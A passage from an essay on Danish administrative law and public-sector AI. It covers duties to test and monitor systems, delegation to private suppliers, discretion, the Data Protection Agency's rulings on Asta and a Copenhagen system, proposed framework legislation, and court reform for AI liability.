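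6. Test sufficiently before using a new or updated system. Motzfeldt reports this as a separate requirement that the Ombudsman introduced in 2022. In his own list, testing appears as a phase that needs lawyers, and for upgrades he speaks of the "analyses" necessary to ensure compliance. The separate duty therefore owes something to her formulation, though it would be odd to demand lawyers at a test that the authority was free to skip. The municipality could keep a set of invented families with the correct payment for each, the system's results and the corrections made.

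7. Monitor the system for as long as it is in use. The Ombudsman wrote in 2022 that the authority "should" follow up on whether the system supports correct application of the law as intended. Motzfeldt states it more strictly, as a duty to monitor continuously. A log should show what staff checked, which errors they found and whether they reopened the decisions those errors had affected.

The upgrade of the tax administration's case files suggests that a large organisation can do most of this. The project moved more than 35 million cases and 350 million documents to a new version with over 9,000 users. Staff from the administration's seven agencies had first mapped many of their processes in workshops, and the analysis showed that the old system could not comply with the rules on deleting personal data. After the launch, representatives of the agencies met regularly, and the administration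 undertook to correct any acknowledged error for all seven, whichever one had found it. The Ombudsman did not test the new version, but nothing in the material led him to investigate further.

Monitoring needs to catch missing decisions as well as wrong amounts, as a benefits case from June 2023 shows. The case concerned the 225-hour rule, under which people on cash assistance can lose part of it if they have not worked enough during the past year. Folketingets Ombudsmand (2023) agreed that it was risky to design a system that could reduce a benefit automatically without anyone sending the recipient a decision. Checking only the amounts might not have revealed this problem, since a reduction can be correct and still reach the recipient without reasons or guidance on how to complain. The ombudsman ended his investigation because the authorities were already correcting the faults.

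### The development and operations lawyer

Motzfeldt's textbook assigns these steps to a new kind of lawyer, the development and operations lawyer (udviklings- og driftsjurist). This lawyer joins the project before there is a system and stays involved after it goes into use, whereas a traditional administrative lawyer often enters a case when there is a decision to draft or defend. Judging by the table of contents that Jurabibliotek publishes, the new lawyer gathers and classifies the legal sources, interprets them so that others can turn them into a program, and looks for places where the law requires individual discretion. Later chapters cover testing, preparing the organisation, and supervising both the authority and its suppliers.

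In an interview with Horten, Motzfeldt said that nobody can blame a data analyst or project manager for not knowing which impact assessment to carry out. She said the lawyer must take responsibility for that and explain it in language that both developers and officials understand. Her co-author Emilie Loiborg, of Horten, doubted that long legal memos were always suited to this. Loiborg also warned that a lawyer who arrives after the design is finished easily becomes the person who has to say no. Jøren Ullits added that the advice must change as the project changes.

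The EFI project supports involving lawyers early, but it also suggests that expertise is not enough. SKAT's debt-collection department, which was responsible for compliance with the rules in its field, reviewed the specification and raised more than 1,000 questions, all of which the project worked through. SKAT still lacked reliable documentation later of what the finished system did. A development lawyer therefore also needs the authority to delay a launch. The Ombudsman required only that expertise be available, so the project's managers can disregard it.

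### What authorities do in practice

Andersen and Røhl (2021) provide the best evidence on whether authorities work this way. In *Offentlige myndigheder, digitalisering og god forvaltning* (*Nordisk Administrativt Tidsskrift*), they compared the legal requirements with what 43 people in and around Danish authorities said about their work in interviews between July 2018 and April 2019. The interviewees included managers responsible for digital casework, outside consultants and senior officials, in fields such as tax, employment, pensions and policing.

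The study focuses on the duty to give reasons, which is set out in the Public Administration Act, and continuous quality control, which had hardly any explicit rules at the time. Andersen and Røhl wanted to know whether officials follow only the written sources or also the principles underlying them, a distinction they take from the Finnish legal theorist Kaarlo Tuori.

More than half of those interviewed mentioned the duty to give reasons, and they knew the statutory rule well. In several authorities, a few key employees maintained a stock of standard passages, sometimes several hundred, which the software combined into a letter. The letter could be hard to understand even if each passage was correct. When staff revised the passages, references between them could also become wrong, giving the citizen an incomplete or mistaken explanation. Some officials were stricter than the law. For instance,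 they believed that all the reasons had to appear in the decision itself, although the law lets an authority refer precisely to another document. They had learned the rule without paying much attention to its purpose, which is partly to help the citizen understand the decision.

The authorities did worse on quality control. The officials assumed that they must update a system when the law changes, but only a minority mentioned any further checks, and those who did mostly talked about whether websites and services were running. A few authorities with advanced technology did more, and one used a machine-learning model internally to measure the accuracy of the simpler model behind its decisions. Several people expected the auditors to carry out some form of control, but usually couldn't say what. Nobody described systematic documentation of quality control, and Andersen and Røhl think this is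 most likely because few authorities worked on quality control systematically. The officials generally saw it as a technical matter rather than a legal one.

Participants described their own work, and the researchers did not observe it or examine the systems. They found some participants by asking earlier ones for names, so the figures cannot be generalised to all authorities. In an open interview, someone may also fail to mention a check that their office performs. KOMBIT, an IT company owned by the association of Danish municipalities, funded part of the research, although the findings are unfavourable to its owners. The interviews took place before the Ombudsman's 2022 opinions, so they cannot show whether those opinions changed anything.

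Still, the study points to a weakness in a doctrine that relies on authorities' own diligence. Motzfeldt derives much of the doctrine from good administrative practice, and Andersen and Røhl found that underlying principles of this sort have little influence on officials unless a statute or an Ombudsman's opinion spells them out. The 2022 opinions put the duty to follow up in writing, so by that reasoning they should have helped. But the rules on representation have been in writing for forty years, and in December 2023 Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's national human rights institution, reported that citizens' difficulties with digital services often arose because authorities paid too little attention to basic rights when they developed them.

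After a 2019 review showed how much work it would take to repair the tax administration's problem areas, the government decided to set up an independent supervisory body for tax, whose reports appear under the name It-tilsynet. In other areas, much depends on the Ombudsman. He based both of his 2022 investigations on documents the authorities gave him and tested neither system. If an authority has no records, he can criticise it for that, as he did with EFI, but he is unlikely to find out how its system has affected citizens.

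## When is a statute needed, and is existing law enough?

Danish lawyers use one word, hjemmel (legal authority), for several problems in this debate. A public body may need a statute before it lets a private company shape its decisions, before it lets a program decide something the law leaves to individual judgement, or before it uses an AI system to process citizens' personal data. A statute that solves one of these problems may not solve the others. Motzfeldt has written mainly about private companies, whereas the bills Danish ministries have recently drafted are about personal data.

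### When only the supplier knows how the system works

In 2015 the tax minister had to tell Parliament that the tax administration, SKAT, had lost control of more than 200 IT systems. According to the minister's statement, which Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen quote, the suppliers, rather than SKAT, had much of the knowledge of how the data and business processes fitted together. The same year, the National Police gave up inviting bids for several key systems because the documentation was so poor that only the original supplier could have made an offer.

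Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen treat this as a constitutional problem as well as a practical one. The Danish constitution vests executive power in the government, and under an old unwritten principle a public body may delegate power over citizens (transfer it to a private body) only if a statute clearly allows it. Practical work needs no such statute, so a municipality can pay a company to look after an elderly woman at home. The company may not, however, decide whether she qualifies for the help.

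With software it is harder to separate the decision from the practical work. If a program calculates what parents pay for day care, whoever wrote the calculation has arguably set the fee before any family applies. The Norwegian researcher Dag Wiese Schartum calls such choices "legal system decisions" and considers them an exercise of public authority. In 2016 Danish scholars, including Motzfeldt, began debating whether the rules on delegation therefore limit what authorities may buy from private suppliers. The Ombudsman cut the debate short in 2017 with an opinion on much simpler technology.

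NemID was the digital identity that people in Denmark used to log in to public services and sign documents. A private company, Nets DanID, developed and ran it after an EU-wide tender in 2008 and decided who could have a NemID. Its contract with the Agency for Digital Government required it to follow a certificate policy but did not mention administrative law, so the contract gave people no right to be heard before the company refused them. No statute regulated NemID either.

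When the Ombudsman asked about this in 2016, the authorities replied that Nets DanID only provided practical assistance, much like a company that cares for the elderly. The Ombudsman pointed out that NemID had changed since the contract was signed. It was voluntary at first, but after Parliament made digital post and self-service mandatory, people needed it to reach large parts of the public sector. The authorities eventually acknowledged that NemID needed a clear statutory framework and promised to start work on one. The Ombudsman's opinion is dated 15 June 2017.

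Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen conclude that the delegation rules apply to digital administration, and that using a privately run system can amount to transferring public power if the system is important enough to citizens. They then make their own argument that this also holds for decision-support and decision-making systems. In the NemID case, the company approved or rejected each applicant, which is fairly close to ordinary delegation, whereas the supplier of a case-processing system may never see an application. The case also ended with a promise of legislation, so the Ombudsman did not have to say how much influence a supplier may have.

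Their argument still allows outsourcing, because they separate interpreting the law from writing the code. Before programming starts, the authority must set out detailed interpretations of the rules for every part of the system that makes decisions. It does this in the good administration impact assessment, which it must review and approve itself. Legal expertise must be available throughout development and operation, so that programmers never settle legal questions alone. If the authority does all this, programming is a technical step that transfers no public power.

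The contract must also give the authority full insight into how the system works and a real ability to control it. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen take this condition from a 2013 opinion, unrelated to IT, in which the Ombudsman said that a delegating authority must be able to vouch, both formally and in reality, for the decision, the handling of the case and all the investigations behind it. They find it hard to see how an authority could do that for a program it cannot inspect.

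Suppose the supplier of a day-care system treats the calculation of sibling discounts as a trade secret. On this argument, the arrangement would be unlawful even if the municipality checked a sample of the fees and found them all correct. The municipality would have to gain access to the calculation, find another supplier or get Parliament to authorise the delegation.

The conditions suit a program built from written rules better than one trained on data. A lawyer can approve a written rule about which siblings count towards the discount. Asta, the profiling tool, relied on patterns in historical data, so nobody had written an interpretation for a lawyer to approve. A contractual right to insight might give the jobcentre the model's weights, but staff would still have to work out what those weights meant for a particular jobseeker.

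### May a program replace individual judgement?

Even an authority that fully controls its system may not be free to automate a decision. Many statutes leave part of the outcome to an assessment of the individual case. An unwritten principle then requires the authority to make that assessment and forbids it from adopting an internal rule that settles every case of a certain kind. Danish lawyers call the forbidden practice skøn under regel, roughly "putting discretion under a rule". Guidelines are acceptable as long as staff can depart from them when a case calls for it.

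For example, a statute might require municipalities to grant cleaning help according to need. A program that gives 30 minutes a week to everyone who lives alone and cannot vacuum would be consistent and easy to test, but a man with severe asthma, who needs his flat cleaned more often, would get the same 30 minutes. A case officer who applied that rule by hand would break the law in the same way, so the ban on such programs follows directly from technology neutrality.

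Motzfeldt, in her textbook, asks the development lawyer to find where the law requires discretion. Developers can then have the program gather facts and do calculations, and pass the case to a case officer for the assessment. This only works if the officer actually assesses the case. To reduce automation bias, Küçüksu and Olsen, in *AI i den offentlige sektor*, suggest training staff in how the system works, showing them several outputs to choose from instead of one recommendation, and having someone outside verify the results. They take these measures from a review by Romeo and Conti.

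If an authority wants to automate the whole decision, Parliament can replace the authority's discretion with criteria that a program can apply. This is one aim of the 2018 policy of digital-ready legislation. In *Digital-ready legislation in Denmark* (2025), Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt studied how the policy worked for the early-pension scheme known as the "Arne pension". The byline gives the third author as Marie Motzfeldt, who is probably Hanne Marie Motzfeldt.

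The article concludes that people's circumstances were too complex for simple, objective rules, even though the scheme should have been a favourable case because politicians had stressed objective criteria since they first promoted it. Drafting such rules also takes thorough knowledge of data and technology, and Parliament is passing laws faster, which leaves less time to acquire that knowledge. One scheme cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that replacing discretion with statutory rules is difficult even when everyone involved wants to, apart from Gøtze's objection to closed criteria.

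### Why the Data Protection Agency stopped Asta

The dispute about personal data comes from EU law. Under article 6 of the GDPR, a public authority may process personal data when this is necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority. The task must have a basis in EU or national law, and the processing must be proportionate. The EU Court has added that the legislation must set clear and precise rules on how far the processing may go. When a case officer reads the file, the statute under which the authority decides the case is normally a sufficient legal basis. Datatilsynet, the Danish Data Protection Agency, has taken a stricter view when an AI system reads it.

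In May 2022 the Data Protection Agency gave its opinion on Asta, a tool that the company Schultz had developed. Section 8(2) of the Act on active employment measures allows the employment minister to make rules about a nationwide digital tool for jobcentres and unemployment insurance funds. The minister had used this power to authorise a similar AI tool from the national labour market agency, but not Asta. The Data Protection Agency concluded that municipalities needed a comparable provision in national law before they could use Asta, and Schultz withdrew the product.

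In November 2023 the agency went further in an opinion on an AI system that Copenhagen municipality wanted to use to identify citizens who might need training and rehabilitation. Sections 86 and 112 of the Social Services Act require municipalities to carry out certain tasks of this kind, but neither the sections nor their preparatory works describe how far a municipality may process personal data for this purpose. The agency called AI-supported casework "fundamentally different" from human casework, because AI can find connections and draw conclusions far beyond a case officer's ability. It also noted that the people concerned were vulnerable and might not foresee that a system would assess them. It therefore concluded that the two sections were not a sufficient basis for running the system.

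Küçüksu and Olsen, both at the law faculty in Copenhagen, object that the agency judged AI in general instead of the specific system. As far as they can see, the agency did not find that the municipality would process irrelevant data, so it objected only to the method. Other authorities cannot tell from the two opinions which features make a system too intrusive, or whether a statute must name the system, the task or merely AI. They also note that the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral.

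Their argument about predictability is persuasive, because a municipality planning a new system can do little with a general statement about what AI can do. They accept that the method can matter, since AI can change the character of the processing and produce conclusions that nobody can explain, and that this may call for a different legal framework. But they want the agency to show that a particular system has these effects before it demands a new statute.

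Küçüksu and Olsen link the uncertainty to what they and others call a "digital graveyard" of abandoned projects. Between 2020 and 2022 the government, the municipalities and the regions launched 40 "signature projects" to try out AI in the public sector. A 2024 evaluation by the consultancy Deloitte found that six of the 22 finished projects it covered had gone into operation. Questions of legal interpretation and unclear legal authority were the second most common difficulty, after data problems. Some municipalities shut down their systems for fear of breaking the rules.

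These figures show that the law was a serious obstacle, but not how many of the 16 projects it stopped. Küçüksu and Olsen also describe AI projects that failed for other reasons. One cost too much for its limited use, and a system that Horsens municipality used to detect benefit fraud made too many errors. The projects that went into operation were generally simpler legally and used less sensitive data, which fits their explanation fairly well.

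### The case for a framework law

Denmark has mostly legislated for AI one system at a time. An amendment to the student-grant act was drafted to let the grants agency use AI when assessing applications for a disability supplement, and a 2025 order allows the Working Environment Authority to use AI in its inspections. Küçüksu and Olsen think this takes up too much legislative time as the technology develops. Legislating for one sector at a time would be quicker, but a case can fall under two acts when only one of them permits AI.

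Küçüksu and Olsen would prefer a framework act on AI in the public sector. It would set general conditions, exclude some uses and let ministers add rules for their own fields in consultation with other ministries. Within those limits, each authority would judge whether AI suited a particular task. They also say that the EU's AI Act prevents member states from adding restrictions of their own, which could make it difficult to exclude uses. They believe Denmark may still set conditions for its authorities' choice to move from manual to AI-supported casework.

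They use Norway and Finland as models. Section 11 of Norway's new public administration act, which the government proposed in April 2025, lets an authority automate casework if it meets all other requirements for that casework. The authority may not automate a decision if the legal basis for the decision prevents this, and it needs special legal authority for the fully automated decisions covered by article 22 of the GDPR. Finland permits full automation only in "easy" cases that involve no discretion, and only with rule-based programs. Machine learning may support a human decision but not replace it. Finnish authorities must also document that their systems are lawful and how they check the quality of automated decisions.

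Neither the Finnish nor the Norwegian model quite fits the Danish problem. Küçüksu and Olsen point out that both countries concentrated on fully automated decisions, while the Danish disputes have been about AI that supports a case officer. Finland's rules do not regulate decision support, so a Danish copy of them would not have given the jobcentres authority to use Asta. The Norwegian section does cover support, but according to its preparatory works it only expresses existing law and does not widen the scope for automation. Küçüksu and Olsen consider it a sufficiently clear legal basis when read together with the principle that more intrusive decisions need clearer authority. The Danish agency might disagree, since it found even two provisions about specific welfare tasks too general.

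### What has happened to the Danish bills?

The government has chosen a general act. It sent a first draft out for consultation on 12 February 2026, but the prime minister called an election 12 days later and the draft lapsed, as Computerworld's *Længe ventet lovforslag klar* (2026) reports. A new version, AI-hjemmelsloven ("the AI legal authority act") for short, followed on 14 September. The consultation notice from the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), set 12 October as the deadline for comments.

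The act would give public bodies a general legal basis for developing and using AI systems when they process personal data as part of their tasks. This breadth is convenient for authorities but is also the main reason for concern. In its response to the February draft, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse*, the Danish College of General Practitioners (DSAM) noted that a single provision would cover everything from routine administration to the analysis of sensitive health data. In Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), the cybersecurity consultant David Ulrik Kristiansen criticises the September draft for not stating clearly enough how people will stay in control. The Data Protection Agency said it would examine what had changed since the earlier consultation, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*.

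A separate draft bill on elder care, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven* from Ældreministeriet (the Ministry for the Elderly), would insert a section 38 a allowing the minister to make rules on AI and similar digital tools where a task under the act requires them. Dataetisk Råd (2025), the council that advises the government and Parliament on data ethics, responded in December 2025 although it was not on the ministry's consultation list. The election cancelled all legislation in progress, so the proposal would have lapsed unless Parliament had already passed it.

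Legislation has gone furthest in employment services, where Asta failed. *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation from KL, the association of Danish municipalities, describes a new legal basis for municipal AI, with an order and guidance dated 1 February 2026. One aim is to let each municipality choose the solution it finds best, which the old rules did not allow. But a legal basis for processing the data would not fix Asta's other weakness, because a decision that relied on an unexplained score could still breach the duty to give reasons.

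### Motzfeldt on reform

In 2019 Motzfeldt considered whether Denmark was likely to reform its administrative law by statute within the next decade. *Towards a Legislative Reform in Denmark?* assumes that the earlier reforms came mainly from a need to protect fundamental values in Danish legal culture. The AI bill falls within that decade, but its main purpose is to give authorities permission to use a technology, whereas the Public Administration Act gave citizens rights against authorities.

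Motzfeldt's most recent proposal, in *Fra Hammurabis lov til strukturudvalget for domstolene* (2026), written with the constitutional lawyer Frederik Waage, concerns the courts. They argue that a state must be able to assign responsibility when AI causes harm. They start from the Babylonian law that put a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner, and ask how a modern court would even find the builder of a digital system. Under section 157 of the Danish Criminal Code, public employees can go to prison for up to four months for gross or repeated negligence, but an error in an AI system may come from any supplier in a long chain.

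The article's public-sector example is EFI, the debt-collection system. In 2017 the government asked a commission of inquiry to assess whether there were grounds for holding anyone responsible for it. After years of questioning witnesses, the commission announced in 2025 that its report would have 85 chapters and appear in 2026. Motzfeldt and Waage ask whether some permanent body could preserve the expertise the commission has built up.

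They believe many people wrongly assume that the Data Protection Agency, the Ombudsman and the courts can already exercise effective control when AI fails. Danish judges are expected to master every field of law and rely on the facts the parties present, so they may be unable to work out why a system went wrong. The Maritime and Commercial Court offers a precedent because it combines legally trained judges with business experts. It can also issue temporary injunctions, which could stop a harmful system while a case is pending.

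Motzfeldt and Waage consider that court well suited to private disputes about AI but are less sure about public administration. For public administration, they also suggest a stronger Ombudsman, the national audit office and new administrative courts with technical expertise as options for debate, without choosing one. Few Danes now sue public authorities, and technical experts on the bench would not by themselves change that.

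Küçüksu and Olsen conflict with Motzfeldt less than they appear to, because they mostly address a different question. They want a statute to settle whether an authority may use AI on personal data, while her doctrine governs what the authority owes the citizen once it does. They agree with her that the Public Administration Act is technology-neutral. They also want authorities to assess how a new system will affect the whole handling of a case as well as data protection, a proposal close to her good administration impact assessment. A statute providing a general basis for processing personal data would not by itself allow a supplier to keep its program secret or a municipality to replace discretion with a formula.

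They differ more on where reform is most urgent. Küçüksu and Olsen want to remove the legal uncertainty that holds projects back, and they think the authorities are best placed to judge whether AI suits a task. Motzfeldt and Waage worry more that nobody will be able to establish what went wrong afterwards, and they present better-equipped courts as a possible alternative to complex regulation. Because they object mainly to the EU's detailed documentation rules, their proposal does not exclude a Danish framework act. But the weak quality control that Andersen and Røhl found is a reason not to expand the permission to use AI much faster than the means of controlling it.
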